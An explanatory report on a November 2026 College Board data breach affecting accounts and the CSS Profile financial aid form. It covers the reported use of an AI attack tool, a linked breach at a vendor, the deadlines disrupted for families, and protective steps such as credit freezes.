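# The College Board data breach of November 2026 and the suspected use of AI tools

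## What are College Board, the CSS Profile and IDOC?

On 27 November 2026 College Board, the US nonprofit that runs the SAT college entrance exam, disclosed that intruders had reached the systems people use to open College Board accounts and apply for financial aid. Its notice, *Security Incident Updates* (2026), gave a "preliminary assessment" that the intruders had used sophisticated AI tools. Inquisitr's *College Board suspends CSS Profile and new sign-ups after hack* (2026), a 28 November summary of press reports, described two further suspicions. A College Board spokesperson said that early findings pointed to ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for breaking into computer systems. College Board also told the news site BleepingComputer that it believed a separate breach, at an outside company storing financial aid information, was linked.

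### The organisation and its accounts

College Board dates from 1899 and had revenue of $1.17 billion in 2024, according to *College Board says ‘sophisticated AI tools’ used to breach user accounts* (Greig, 2026), which takes the revenue figure from the news organisation ProPublica. It is a membership organisation and reaches more than 7 million students a year, according to its mission statement, which the charity-rating site Charity Navigator reproduces. More than 1.95 million students in the high school class of 2026 took the SAT, and over six million took the SAT or a related PSAT test in the 2025–26 school year, according to College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100, Nearly 2 Million Students* (2026). College Board also runs Advanced Placement (AP), a programme of college-level courses and exams for high school students, and BigFuture, a website for planning college and careers.

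None of these figures is the number of accounts, which readers would want to know after a breach. College Board's *Privacy Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of account. Students need a student account to register for tests directly, see their scores and send them to colleges. Professional accounts are for teachers, other representatives of schools and colleges, and people who administer exams. They give access to the tools for running College Board exams, the AP teaching resources and the financial aid programme tools, so some professional accounts probably also give access to records about other people.

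Some student accounts belong to parents. College Board's *Information for Parents* explains that a divorced or separated parent who has to file financial information separately opens a student account in their own name. Former students may also still have accounts. Closing an account does not delete the information in it, and the Privacy Statement sets no general time limit on keeping US users' information. College Board may keep it "as needed for legitimate educational purposes", among other grounds.

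### The CSS Profile and the federal form

American students apply for financial aid using one or both of two forms. The Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA) goes to the US Department of Education and determines eligibility for federal aid and often for state aid. The CSS Profile (CSS stands for College Scholarship Service) is College Board's online form, which colleges and scholarship programmes use to award non-federal aid. Hundreds of institutions use it, and it gives access to billions of dollars in grants and scholarships each year, according to College Board's *How to Complete the CSS Profile®*.

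Colleges tend to want more detail about a family's finances when they award their own money than the government does. According to NerdWallet's *CSS Profile*, the form counts home equity and the value of family farms and small businesses, all of which the FAFSA leaves out, and asks about costs such as medical expenses. Colleges can add their own questions. MEFA's *What Do I Include on the CSS Profile*, a guide from a Massachusetts college-financing authority, lists the cash in the family's accounts, the home's purchase price and year, its current market value, every loan against it, and any rental property or second home.

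The full form has over 200 questions, according to WTOP's *How to Complete the CSS Profile* (2025), but more than half of participating institutions have adopted a shorter version. College Board's *CSS Profile*, a page for enrolment staff, recommends the shorter version for low-income applicants and families with simple finances.

Each college decides who must file the CSS Profile, and a student who doesn't want aid from the college's own funds can usually skip it. Columbia University's *27-28 CSS Profile* requires the form from anyone applying for a Columbia University Grant. If the parents live apart, Columbia requires a separate form from each of them, with information about any step-parents. The FAFSA, by contrast, considers only one parent's income after a divorce. Students must also file again for each year in which they want institutional aid. College Board therefore handles financial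 information about many people who are not applying to college, including enrolled undergraduates, parents in two households, and some of the parents' new spouses.

The form opens on 1 October for the following academic year, and each college sets its own deadline. The dates below, for first-year students entering in autumn 2027, come from USC's *Dates & Deadlines*, Syracuse University's *Dates and Deadlines* and the University of Rochester's *Prospective Undergraduates*. Early decision applicants, unlike early action applicants, promise to attend if admitted.

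| College | Early rounds | Regular decision |
|---|---|---|
| USC (University of Southern California) | 1 November (early decision), 15 November (early action) | 3 February |
| Syracuse University | 1 November (early action), 15 November (early decision) | 5 January |
| University of Rochester | 1 December (early decision I), 5 January (early decision II) | 15 February |

College Board announced on 27 November that the form was unavailable. By then, the early deadlines at USC and Syracuse had passed. Rochester's first deadline was four days away, and the regular deadlines at all three universities were still to come. So many families had already submitted their data, and many others had yet to file.

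### One application, step by step

Nadia Brandt is an invented applicant. She is seventeen, her parents are divorced, she lives with her mother, and she is applying to Rochester and Columbia.

She opened her College Board account a year ago to register for the SAT. This gave College Board her name, her email address and the details it can later use to verify her identity. When someone asks to see or delete their data, College Board verifies them by name, date of birth and a security phrase or security questions, and if necessary by the phone number on the account. After the test, College Board also holds her scores.

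In October Nadia signs in to the CSS Profile. College Board's *A step-by-step to completing the CSS Profile* tells applicants to use their existing username and password from the SAT, PSAT or AP, so the same login now gives access to both her scores and her family's finances. Her mother works on the form in Nadia's account, as College Board recommends for the parent a student lives with. They enter an address, a telephone number, Nadia's date of birth, citizenship and expected graduation date, and then the household's income, assets and tax information. For entry in 2027 they report income from 2025, because the form uses income from two years earlier.

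They also enter Nadia's Social Security number, which US tax authorities, employers and lenders use to identify people. College Board's descriptions are inconsistent about whether the form collects this number. *CSS Profile and IDOC*, a privacy page, mentions it only in connection with the documents that families upload later. But College Board warns on its page for parents that a mistyped number will keep two parents' applications from being linked, and The College Investor, a personal finance site, marks the student's number as required in its field-by-field guide. It seems safest to assume that the form collects it.

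The form takes the family several evenings, and the website saves their answers as they go, so College Board holds a good deal of financial information before Nadia has sent anything to a college. Other companies may hold it too. The Privacy Statement lists "processing CSS Profile applications and requests for financial information" among the jobs for which College Board passes personal data to outside companies, and College Board says in its terms of service for the CSS Profile and IDOC that it "engages third parties as necessary" to provide both. Neither document names the companies.

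Nadia's father files separately. He opens his own account, registered as a student account under his name, and enters his income and assets. He and Nadia's mother use the same website, but neither can see the other's form.

Nadia then submits and pays $41, which is $25 for the first college and $16 for the second. She would have paid nothing if her family's income had been $100,000 or less. The card number goes to a payment company, and College Board keeps only a token, which lets it refer to the card without storing the full number. College Board sends her answers only to Rochester and Columbia, and each college receives the items it asked for. Both colleges then have copies that College Board does not control.

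Some weeks later, Nadia gets an email asking for proof. She has to send it through College Board's Institutional Documentation Service (IDOC), which collects families' tax and income documents and distributes them to colleges. Only some applicants get this email, though certain colleges ask everyone. Swarthmore College, according to its page *What is IDOC?*, requires all applicants who are US citizens, including returning students, to send their documents this way. According to College Board's *Institutional Documentation Service (IDOC)*, families can expect to upload tax returns and W-2 forms (yearly wage statements from US employers) for the student and all parents. Nadia checks the family information on the screen and uploads the files. A federal tax return includes the Social Security numbers of the filers and their dependants, so if her mother claims Nadia's younger brother as a dependant,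 his number is now in the system too.

Over 100 institutions use IDOC, and they receive images and data within three to five business days after documents reach a processing centre, according to *Financial Aid Management*, which College Board writes for colleges. Staff can view the images on a College Board website and import the main figures from the tax returns and W-2s into their campus systems. A 2016 College Board brochure, *IDOC Institutional Documentation Service*, adds that each college receives a file with all the images of its applicants' documents at the end of the processing cycle. Colleges can also use documents that other colleges have requested, so if Columbia has already asked Nadia for a document that Rochester needs too, Rochester can open it in IDOC without asking her again.

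By the new year, College Board and two universities have the Brandts' tax returns, and quite possibly one or more outside companies do too. If Nadia enrols and wants aid again, she files a new form the following autumn.

### Three stores of data

College Board's statements about the breach make sense only if one keeps three kinds of information apart.

Nadia gave basic account information, including her name and email address, when she signed up. Marx (2026), in *College Board says hackers likely used AI to access student accounts*, reported on 29 November that the intruders had accessed some users' names and email addresses. These details are useful mainly for writing convincing fraudulent emails, and are not enough by themselves to open a bank account in Nadia's name.

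Financial aid information covers the answers on the CSS Profile and the documents in IDOC. It is by far the most sensitive of the three, and the most widely copied, because College Board collects it from families to send to colleges.

College Board calls its store of test scores and exam content the "repository". On 2 December, College Board (2026) wrote on its incident page that it had "no evidence of improper access" to test scores and content. This statement covers only the repository and not tax returns, though it is easy to read as a general reassurance.

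This division is by subject matter and may not match how College Board arranges its servers. Nadia uses one password to reach her account details, her scores, her CSS Profile and her IDOC documents. An intruder who copies a table of names and email addresses has data from only one store, but an intruder who takes over Nadia's account may be able to see something from all three, though only about her and her family. The password resets that College Board has reported therefore deserve separate attention from the data it says the intruders could view.

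### Terms from security and AI

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. For example, a shop's website might show a visitor another customer's invoice when the visitor changes one digit in the web address. In penetration testing, specialists hired by an organisation look for such flaws by attacking its systems with permission, using largely the same techniques as criminals. A vendor here is an outside company that stores or processes data for another organisation. The firms that handle CSS Profile applications for College Board are vendors, and a vulnerability in a vendor's software can expose the Brandts' tax returns even if College Board's own systems are secure.

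A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, including computer code. ChatGPT is built on one. On its own, a language model only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a network scanner, so that it can carry out a task in many steps with little human input. The agent uses the result of each action to choose the next. An agentic attack framework is software that directs such agents through the stages of an intrusion. One example is ARTEX, which was published in summer 2026 for penetration testing.

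After an attack, investigators look for indicators of compromise, which are traces that tie the intrusion to a known tool or group, such as a network address or a file left on a server. They use these for attribution, which means judging who carried out the attack or which tool the attackers used. Answering one of these questions may not answer the other. Anyone can download an open-source tool such as ARTEX, so finding it in an intrusion would not by itself identify the person running it.

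## What happened, and what did the attackers reach?

On Thursday 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, College Board users began reporting that someone was resetting their passwords without their knowledge. *Nonprofit that runs the SAT says some of its student accounts were hacked* (Marcelo and Gecker, Associated Press, 2026) attributes this date to Massie Ritsch, College Board's spokesperson.

The most detailed case comes from a parent who spoke to BleepingComputer, as relayed by Inquisitr. College Board had emailed the parent's son that someone using a device in North Bergen, New Jersey, had changed his password. The son knew nothing about it, but he was able to get back into his account and set a new password. Other users posted similar notices on Reddit with the same location. Some students' old passwords no longer worked, and they could not reset them manually. College Board's customer support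 was closed for the holiday, and the parent feared this had kept some families locked out for longer.

The location in the notices is weak evidence of where the intruders were, because websites usually estimate it from a device's network address, and people who break into accounts often route their traffic through rented servers. But the same small town appeared in several notices, which suggests that the password changes had a common origin.

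### From the first statement to the December SAT

College Board published its first statement on the evening of Friday 27 November. It wrote that it had found unauthorised activity, that the intruders had reached the systems for creating accounts and submitting CSS Profile applications, and that it had switched off both services.

On 28 November, Ritsch said early findings indicated that the breach affected a "small subset" of College Board's millions of accounts, according to Reuters' *Cyberattack on SAT administrator College Board exposed user data, organization says* (2026). He said names and email addresses were exposed, and that investigators were still assessing the effect on people who had used the CSS Profile. The same day, BleepingComputer published College Board's explanation of how the intruders got in and reported a breach at a vendor. College Board said that no attacker had contacted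 it, and BleepingComputer had seen no group claim responsibility.

College Board updated its page on Sunday 29 November. A spokesperson said the organization was in touch with the FBI, according to ABC News' *College Board investigating possible AI cyberattack that exposed user data* (2026). ABC News found the financial aid portal still down that night.

On Monday Ritsch told the Associated Press that "only a subset" of accounts were affected and declined to elaborate. He said College Board was still investigating when the intruders first got in. Users noticed something on 26 November, but the intrusion may have begun hours or weeks earlier.

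The CSS Profile was still unavailable on Tuesday 1 December, when some aid applications were due. On Wednesday College Board revised its page again and confirmed that the SAT would go ahead on Saturday 5 December. It asked test takers and testing staff to check before arriving that they could sign in. On the morning of the test, Bennett (2026) reported in the short news item *College Board* that outside cybersecurity experts were helping to restore the CSS Profile. College Board had given no date for its return.

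### Two versions of the incident page

College Board's official account of the intrusion changed little between 27 November and 2 December. The later version of its page added one sentence about notifying federal law enforcement to the four paragraphs at the top and otherwise left them unchanged.

College Board also added ten questions and answers, most of them about practical matters such as the December SAT, disabled accounts, passwords that no longer work, and new sign-in codes. Some of this material predates 2 December. ABC News quoted a sentence about the disruption from the Sunday update, and the Associated Press was describing the codes and disabled accounts by Monday.

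One of the new questions is about what data was involved, and College Board answered it by repeating its statement of 27 November almost unchanged. It gave no number of accounts and no start date. On the page, College Board refers only to "basic account information", and the phrase "names and email addresses" comes from Ritsch. Neither version mentions the vendor or a vulnerability, two of the most important things College Board had told reporters.

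There may be good reasons for this. Organisations often learn during an investigation that their first figures were wrong, and lawyers tend to prefer wording that will not need correcting. But it means much of what follows is based on remarks to journalists, some of which are available only in other outlets' summaries.

### The sign-up page

College Board told BleepingComputer that the intruders had used AI-powered tools to find a vulnerability in the sign-up page for professional accounts, then exploited it to get in. Inquisitr, CyberSec24's *College Board Breach Triggered Unauthorized Password Resets* (2026) and ThreatRoundup's *College Board Breach Hits Financial Aid Forms* (2026) all reported this, but they were summarising the same BleepingComputer article, so they amount to one source. Still, the claim is specific, it came from the organisation with the most reason to know, and it fits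 College Board's decision to stop all new sign-ups.

College Board has not described the vulnerability, but in general a mistake in a registration page can expose the data of people who registered long ago.

Most pages that handle personal data require a login, which the server uses to determine what a visitor may see. A sign-up page can't require one because its visitors don't have accounts yet, but it still needs some connection to the database of existing accounts. When a teacher enters an email address, for instance, the server has to check whether that address already belongs to someone. A well-built system returns only a short message that the address is taken. If the developers have made a mistake, the server may return more of the record than the page needs, including the account holder's name and email address. A visitor using the page normally might never notice, because the extra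 information may not appear on the screen.

A similar mistake can affect password resets. Creating an account and resetting a forgotten password both involve setting a password and sending an email, so developers often build them on shared code. If that code does not properly check who is making a request, a stranger at the sign-up page may be able to trigger actions meant only for the account's owner or a College Board employee.

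College Board has not given enough detail to show how a vulnerability in a page for teachers led to student accounts and the CSS Profile. Student and professional accounts may share a database, or the intruders may have used the page to obtain a professional account with more access than it should have had. Both explanations are consistent with what College Board has said.

### Starting a reset and taking over an account

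College Board wrote on 27 November, and again on 2 December, that the intruders were able "to initiate password resets in some cases". On most websites anyone can start a reset of anyone else's password, so this wording does not necessarily mean that the intruders completed any resets.

Suppose an intruder requests a password reset for Nadia Brandt, the invented applicant from the previous section. The server creates a secret link or code and emails it to the address on her account. Her old password normally keeps working in the meantime. Nadia ignores the email, which she did not request, and the link or code eventually expires. The intruder has learned at most that the account exists.

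To take over the account, the intruder has to finish the reset. That requires access to Nadia's inbox, some other way to get the link, or another vulnerability that makes the link unnecessary. Once the intruder sets a new password, Nadia's old one stops working, and many websites then email the owner about the change.

Some press reports have blurred this difference. Marx wrote that the hackers could reset passwords in some cases, while CyberSec24 wrote that they had reset some passwords. Otto (2026), in *College Board limits services as it investigates security incident*, stayed closer to College Board's wording, referring to "password-reset requests".

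However, the looser wording may turn out to be right, because it seems more likely than not that the intruders completed some resets. The parent told BleepingComputer about an email confirming a password change, which one would expect after a completed reset, and students could not sign in with their old passwords. Part of this could have a harmless explanation. College Board has been resetting passwords itself as a precaution and has not said when it began, and its system could conceivably send a badly worded notice when a reset has only started. But neither explanation easily accounts for people being locked out on Thanksgiving itself, with notices that gave the same location in New Jersey. College Board has neither confirmed nor denied that the intruders completed any resets.

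An intruder who only viewed Nadia's registration details has her name and email address, but one who signed in as Nadia could probably read her CSS Profile too. The son in the BleepingComputer article had already submitted his CSS Profile and uploaded the family's tax returns through IDOC. His parent said the family had no way of knowing how long an intruder had been in the account, or whether anyone had downloaded anything. College Board may be able to find out from its records of sign-ins and downloads, if they are detailed enough, but it has not published any such findings.

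### What College Board has and has not said

The table gives College Board's position on each point, with the date of the statement or of the report that carried it.

| Subject | College Board's position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for creating accounts and submitting CSS Profile applications | The intruders had access | 27 November |
| Names and email addresses | The intruders could view them for a "small subset" of accounts | 28 November |
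| Password resets | The intruders could start them "in some cases" | 27 November, repeated 2 December |
| Repository of test scores and content | "No evidence of improper access" | 27 November, repeated 2 December |
| Effect on CSS Profile users | Investigators were still assessing it | 28 November |
| Number of affected accounts | No figure | 30 November |
| Start and length of the intrusion | Still under investigation | 30 November |
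| Nature of the vulnerability | No details beyond its place in the sign-up page for professional accounts | 28 November |

"Small subset" could mean a few hundred accounts or 70,000 people, which would be one per cent of the seven million students the College Board reaches each year.

College Board has been least clear about financial aid data. It says that the intruders had access to the system for submitting CSS Profile applications, and that this access allowed them to see basic account information. It has not said whether they could read the applications themselves. Nor has it said on its page that there is "no evidence" of access to CSS Profile answers or IDOC documents, as it did for test scores. This does not mean that the intruders took financial data, as investigators may not have known yet.

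The reassurance that "no evidence" provides depends on how good the search was. Investigators can usually tell whether someone opened a database only if the system recorded it, the records survived, and they have had time to read them. An intruder who signs in with valid credentials may also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary user.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before any search there is a 20% chance that the intruders reached the test repository. A hurried first look would detect such access 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 15% (0.2 × 0.7, divided by 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8). If a thorough search that would detect access 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. College Board could justifiably put the same sentence on its page after either search.

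College Board can't have had much evidence for its statement on 27 November, one day after the first reports from users. By 2 December the statement probably deserved somewhat more weight, because investigators had had longer to look and College Board still stood by it, though it kept the words "to date". It is unclear how much more weight, because College Board has not said which records it examined or whether the search was complete.

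Some outlets made a stronger claim than College Board did on its own page. ThreatRoundup wrote that College Board "confirms" the intruders did not touch test scores or exam questions, and CyberSec24 reported that no one had accessed the repository.

### Containment

College Board had switched off new sign-ups and the CSS Profile by the evening of 27 November. Stopping sign-ups closed the reported way in, or at least made it harder for the intruders to use. Taking the CSS Profile offline kept them away from the most sensitive information but caused serious problems for families with deadlines. People with existing accounts could still sign in, though some functions were missing.

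College Board also disabled accounts in which it had detected unauthorised activity and emailed the owners about how to regain access. Disabling an account stops an intruder who has completed a reset, but only where College Board has spotted the activity. It also temporarily locks out the owner, who may have to ask College Board's support staff for help.

College Board also signed users out of active sessions. When someone signs in to a website, the server usually gives their browser a temporary pass so they do not have to enter the password on every page. On some sites, the pass remains valid even after the password changes. Ending the sessions forces everyone, including any intruder already signed in, to sign in again.

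Users then had to choose new passwords, though it is not entirely clear how many. Otto wrote that College Board had required it of "some users", whereas Bennett wrote that users with accounts would have to do it. ThreatRoundup reported a plan to force resets for affected students and for SAT proctors before the December test. College Board wrote on 2 December that it was "resetting users' passwords proactively", without saying whether it meant all users.

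Because of these resets, people who had just received suspicious emails about their passwords then received genuine ones. College Board said on 2 December that its emails direct users to CollegeBoard.org and that it never asks for an old password or a Social Security number during a reset.

The most lasting change is probably the one-time code that College Board now sends by email or text message and requires at every sign-in. A stolen or newly reset password is no longer enough to open an account. The code offers less protection to people who receive it by email, because an intruder who controls their inbox could reset the password and read the code there.

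College Board has notified federal law enforcement and says it will continue to work with the authorities. An FBI spokesperson declined to discuss the case with the Associated Press.

Ritsch said on 30 November that College Board had found no further unauthorised activity since taking these steps. This statement, too, covers only what investigators had found, and it came just a few days after the first measures. But it is somewhat easier to believe than the early statement about test scores, because investigators now knew what kind of activity to look for and College Board had closed the page through which the intruders reportedly entered.

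## How is a vendor's breach connected?

In comments that BleepingComputer published on 28 November, College Board said that a vendor storing submitted financial aid information had suffered a separate breach at the same time. It believed the two breaches were linked, and an investigation into what the intruders had accessed at the vendor was under way. College Board's new passwords and sign-in codes protect its own website but not the financial aid data it has passed to other companies.

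These facts come from Inquisitr and ThreatRoundup, which again rely on the same BleepingComputer article. Inquisitr produces its stories with AI tools, which is a reason for some caution, but the two summaries agree closely. The one difference is that ThreatRoundup first refers to a vendor "holding aid documents". If that is literally true, the vendor has the tax returns and other files that families upload through IDOC, as well as their answers on the CSS Profile. But ThreatRoundup later uses the broader phrase "submitted financial aid information", so "documents" may only be shorthand.

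Neither summary names the vendor, and College Board had still not listed the vendor's breach on its incident page on 2 December. Otto's and Greig's articles of 30 November, which relied mainly on College Board's public statements, did not mention it either, and College Board did not answer Greig's questions about the nature of the attacks. A family that read the official page and a couple of good news stories could easily have missed the vendor's breach. Guessing the name from a list of College Board's suppliers would be a mistake, because a wrong guess would harm an innocent company and misdirect worried families.

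### How much the timing shows

The two summaries do not give College Board's reasons for believing in a link, though the timing is presumably one of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if College Board shared sensitive data with ten vendors, and each had a serious breach once every ten years on average, the chance that one of the ten had a breach in any given week would be about 2% (10 × 0.1 ÷ 52). A coincidence would therefore be unusual but far from impossible, and it becomes more likely when attackers are unusually busy. Greig lists recent incidents involving ARTEX in Japan, South Korea and Europe.

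"At the same time" could also refer to when the two organisations discovered their breaches. An organisation that finds intruders will often ask its vendors to check their own systems, and a vendor that does so may find a break-in from months earlier. The two discoveries would then fall in the same week even if the intrusions were unrelated.

### Four possible links

If College Board is right, "linked" could still mean several things, with quite different consequences for the data.

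The same people may have broken into both organisations separately. Someone who wants American families' financial records has good reason to attack both the organisation that collects them and a company that stores them. If the break-ins were separate, investigators would expect to find two independent ways in and no traffic between the two victims. They would also look for signs of the same attackers in both, such as the same rented servers or the same unusual password on a hidden program.

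Finding ARTEX at both organisations would not be enough to show that the same group breached them. According to Otto, the FBI has warned that criminals and state-linked groups have used the tool since at least August, so two unrelated groups could leave similar traces.

Separate intrusions would also need separate investigations. Even if College Board established that the intruders saw only names and email addresses on its own servers, families could not infer from that what the same people had copied from the vendor.

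The intruders may also have stolen access at one organisation and used it at the other. Some College Board employees probably have logins for the vendor's system, to look up files or fix problems. College Board's software may also use a stored key, a long secret string that works like a password for programs. An intruder who found a login or key on College Board's servers could use it to sign in to the vendor's system.

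The vendor's records would then contain a successful sign-in by a valid user, perhaps from an unfamiliar network address, with no earlier sign of a break-in. Investigators would check whether the intruders had already opened a College Board file containing that login or key. The amount of data exposed would depend on what the login or key permits. A support worker's login might open one family's file at a time, while a key for making backups might open all of them.

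The theft could instead have gone from the vendor to College Board, though this fits less well with College Board's account of how the intruders got in. Intruders who already had a working login would have had less need to find a vulnerability in a sign-up page.

A direct connection between the two systems could have had much the same effect. Suppose that when Nadia Brandt submits her CSS Profile, College Board's server automatically passes her answers to the vendor's server, which is set up to trust requests from College Board. An intruder who controls College Board's server can send requests over the same connection. The vendor would see requests coming from College Board's usual network addresses, though there might be far too many of them or they might arrive in an odd order. Investigators might be able to trace the commands to the intruder only through College Board's own records.

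The damage would depend on how the developers set up the connection. If College Board's server can only deliver new applications, an intruder could perhaps read those passing through but not those already stored. If the server can also retrieve old applications, for example so families can see what they submitted, the intruder might be able to retrieve everyone's.

Taking the CSS Profile offline may have closed such a route, and it has stopped families from submitting new forms. Some colleges are also bypassing College Board. In Alonso (2026), *College Board Hack Delays Early Applicants and Impacts SAT Takers*, a Grinnell spokesperson said the college was telling affected applicants how to send it documents securely. This presumably keeps those documents away from College Board's vendor, but it doesn't protect files the vendor already had.

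The last possibility is a flaw in software that both organisations use. Such a flaw caused serious trouble for American colleges in 2023, when attackers exploited a vulnerability in MOVEit, a program for transferring files. One victim was the National Student Clearinghouse, which verifies enrolment and degrees for colleges. The University of Illinois System told students that the attackers might have obtained their data from the Clearinghouse but had not compromised the university's own computers.

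Washington State University did not use MOVEit, but it heard from several vendors that did, including the Clearinghouse and TIAA, a financial services company. Boise State was connected through a vendor's vendor. TIAA reported that the breach had affected Pension Benefit Information, a company with which TIAA shared data. College Board's vendor may likewise have passed information to companies that families have never heard of.

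If attackers breached College Board and its vendor through the same software flaw, investigators would expect to find the affected product at both, with similar malicious requests in each one's records. They would probably also find other victims, including some with no connection to financial aid. According to Tom's Guide, attackers used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite to enter many organisations, including the University of Phoenix, where the exposed data included Social Security and bank account numbers. Such attacks may expose any data that a customer kept in the product or that could be reached through it, so two victims of the same flaw can lose very different data.

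A shared flaw seems the least likely of these explanations, because College Board said the vulnerability was in its own sign-up page for professional accounts. It is still possible, since developers often build sign-up pages from ready-made components, and the vendor could have used the same one. Stolen access or a direct connection seems somewhat more likely, because the intruders had reached the system for submitting CSS Profile applications, a likely place to find a route to a company that stores them. But College Board apparently called the vendor's breach "separate", which is a slightly odd word for an intrusion that passed through its own servers. There is too little evidence to be very confident either way.

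More than one of these explanations could be true. The same people might have used a vulnerability to enter College Board's systems, found a key there, and then discovered a second way into the vendor's system.

It may take time to find out what the intruders took. San Mateo County Community College District told students in *National Student Clearinghouse Data Breach* that the Clearinghouse had not yet identified which sensitive information the attackers had accessed, or whose it was. The lack of an early answer from College Board's vendor is therefore not good evidence of the size of the loss.

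### A leaked email address and a leaked aid file

Names and email addresses are the only personal details College Board has specifically confirmed that the intruders could view. A criminal who has Nadia's name and email address can write to her about her CSS Profile to try to get her password or her mother's card number. This works only if Nadia or her mother is deceived. Nadia can ignore the message, and she can change her email address if the fraudulent emails become a nuisance.

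A criminal with the family's aid file may not need to deceive Nadia. Her mother's Social Security number, address and date of birth are often enough to apply for a credit card in the mother's name. The tax documents add the mother's income and employer, so the application will look right to a lender.

The criminal could also file a false tax return to try to collect a refund. The US tax authority, the IRS, can verify the identity of electronic filers by asking for the adjusted gross income on their previous year's return. The 2025 returns that families upload this season would contain the figure needed to file in their name in early 2027.

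The family cannot undo most of this by changing a password. The US government rarely issues a new Social Security number, and the family can't change last year's income. After an earlier breach, the CSU System, which includes Colorado State University, urged people to watch for identity theft for the next 12 to 24 months. That may catch most of the early fraud, but criminals can use a Social Security number for much longer. Nadia is seventeen and may have no credit history, and her brother is younger. Someone could borrow money in either child's name for years before a bank rejected that child's own first application.

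An aid file also exposes people who never opened a College Board account, such as a brother or step-parent whose details are on the form. They may be hard to reach after a breach and may not understand why they are receiving a letter. Ars Technica's *My SSN was exposed in a breach at Columbia* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a June 2025 breach at Columbia University exposed 1.8 million Social Security numbers, along with admissions, enrolment and financial aid information. Some victims had no connection to Columbia, including the article's writer, who found out in February 2026 from a photo of a letter.

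The vendor's breach could also involve many more people. An intruder who takes over a College Board account gets one family's information, whereas a vendor's database may hold files on thousands of families. Over 230 colleges require the CSS Profile, according to Alonso. College Board has not said whether the vendor stores applications for only some of these colleges or also has files from earlier years.

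The vendor's breach could turn out to be fairly harmless. The intruders may have reached the vendor's office email but not its database, or they may have copied encrypted files, which nobody can read without a key. Encryption helps only if the intruders did not get the key too. It also does little against someone who signs in as an authorised user, because the system decrypts the files for that person automatically.

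But the vendor's breach can matter more than the confirmed exposure even if the chance of a serious loss is small. Suppose one in 10,000 people whose email address leaks loses $500 to a fraudulent message, an average of 5 cents each. Suppose also that one in 100 people whose aid file leaks loses $1,000, an average of $10 each. If there were a 5% chance that the intruders had copied a family's file, the expected loss would be 50 cents per person, ten times that from an email address that had certainly leaked. These figures are also invented, and they leave out the hours that victims of identity theft spend on the phone to banks and the tax authority.

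## What does the breach mean for students, families and colleges?

The CSS Profile went offline on Friday 27 November and was still down the following Tuesday, when many colleges had early decision deadlines. For most families, this disruption has been the main effect of the breach so far. The risk of fraud will last much longer, and its size depends largely on what data the vendor lost.

### The 1 December deadlines

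Applicants who had an account but had not finished the form could sign in but not continue. Those without an account were worse off because they could not create one. A student who took the ACT, the SAT's main competitor, may never have needed a College Board account before applying for aid, and a divorced parent may open one only to file separately. Marcelo and Gecker described a mother who wanted to know when new users could sign up, because her child had a scholarship application due that Tuesday. Such families need College Board to restore both sign-ups and the form, and sign-ups may well come back later, since the intruders reportedly got in through a sign-up page.

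A late CSS Profile matters most in early decision, because applicants usually get an answer in mid-December, along with an aid offer if they asked for one. Without the form, a college can't easily work out its own grant. It can postpone the offer, or estimate one from the FAFSA and the family's tax returns and correct it later. The FAFSA asks for less information, so the estimate could be quite inaccurate for a family like the Brandts. Colleges generally release early decision students from their commitment if the aid is too low for them to attend, but students need to know the figure in time to apply elsewhere, and many regular deadlines fall in early January.

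College Board said it was contacting every institution that uses the CSS Profile to encourage flexibility, but it can't make them extend a deadline. *College Board Takes CSS Profile Offline After Hack* (Farrington, 2026) reported that none of eight colleges with deadlines on 1 or 2 December had posted an extension by 29 November. That was the Sunday of Thanksgiving weekend, when most aid offices were probably closed, so the finding is weak evidence that colleges meant to hold applicants to the date. Alonso repeated the finding on 2 December but did not describe a newer check.

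Colleges and advisers gave reporters more encouraging news. Brendan Williams of uAspire, a Boston nonprofit that helps students get to college, told Alonso that colleges with upcoming deadlines were being flexible. Grinnell told applicants that the outage would not affect their eligibility for aid, but it had no 1 December deadline and had not decided whether to change any of its dates.

The outage does not affect the FAFSA, and Farrington advised families with a deadline that week to file it on time and to contact each aid office. Asking for any extension in writing seems sensible, because a general promise of flexibility may be hard to rely on in January.

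On the morning of 5 December, College Board still had no date for the form's return. Williams hoped it would be back before the holiday break, so that students could get help from school counsellors and community organisations. If it isn't, the delay will probably be hardest on students whose parents can't help them with the form at home.

### The December SAT

The SAT on 5 December was the last one before most high school seniors apply to enter college in autumn 2027, according to Alonso. Students take the test on a computer and sign in with their College Board account, so a student who was locked out that morning might not have been able to start. This is presumably why College Board asked test takers to check their sign-in before they arrived.

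College Board's spokesperson told Marcelo and Gecker on 30 November that he knew of no problems administering the SAT. There had been little opportunity for any, because the previous sitting was on 7 November, almost three weeks before users reported the password resets. On the morning of 5 December it was too early to know how that day's test had gone.

### Fake messages

Criminals who have the leaked names and email addresses can write convincing fake messages, because College Board is sending real emails about passwords and colleges are writing to applicants about missing aid forms. In October, an email asking Nadia Brandt to send her mother's tax return by some route other than IDOC would have looked suspicious. Now Grinnell has a good reason to send applicants a similar email, and a criminal can imitate it.

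A fake email can repeat College Board's genuine instructions but link to a copy of its site, so it is safer to type the address into the browser than to follow the link in any email that appears to come from College Board. If the message is about financial aid, the family can call the college's aid office using the number on the college's website. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gives similar advice about suspicious messages.

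The sign-in codes that College Board has introduced give limited protection against this kind of fraud. Suppose Nadia types her password into a copy of the site. The criminal's software can enter it on the real site within seconds, and College Board then sends Nadia a genuine code. When the fake page asks for the code and she types it in, the criminal can use it to get into her account. So she should enter a code only on a page she opened herself, and never read one out to a caller.

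### Social Security numbers and tax documents

Being careful with email won't be enough if the vendor lost financial aid files.

The FTC recommends considering a credit freeze when a Social Security number leaks. Before approving a loan or credit card, a lender normally requests the applicant's credit history from at least one of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A freeze stops a bureau from releasing that history to a new lender, who will then usually refuse the application. Freezes are free, but a person has to request one from each bureau. Federal law gives the bureaus one business day to apply a freeze after an online or telephone request, and one hour to lift it.

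Federal PLUS loans for parents and most private student loans involve a credit check, so a parent who freezes their credit in December may have to lift the freeze the following summer to borrow for college.

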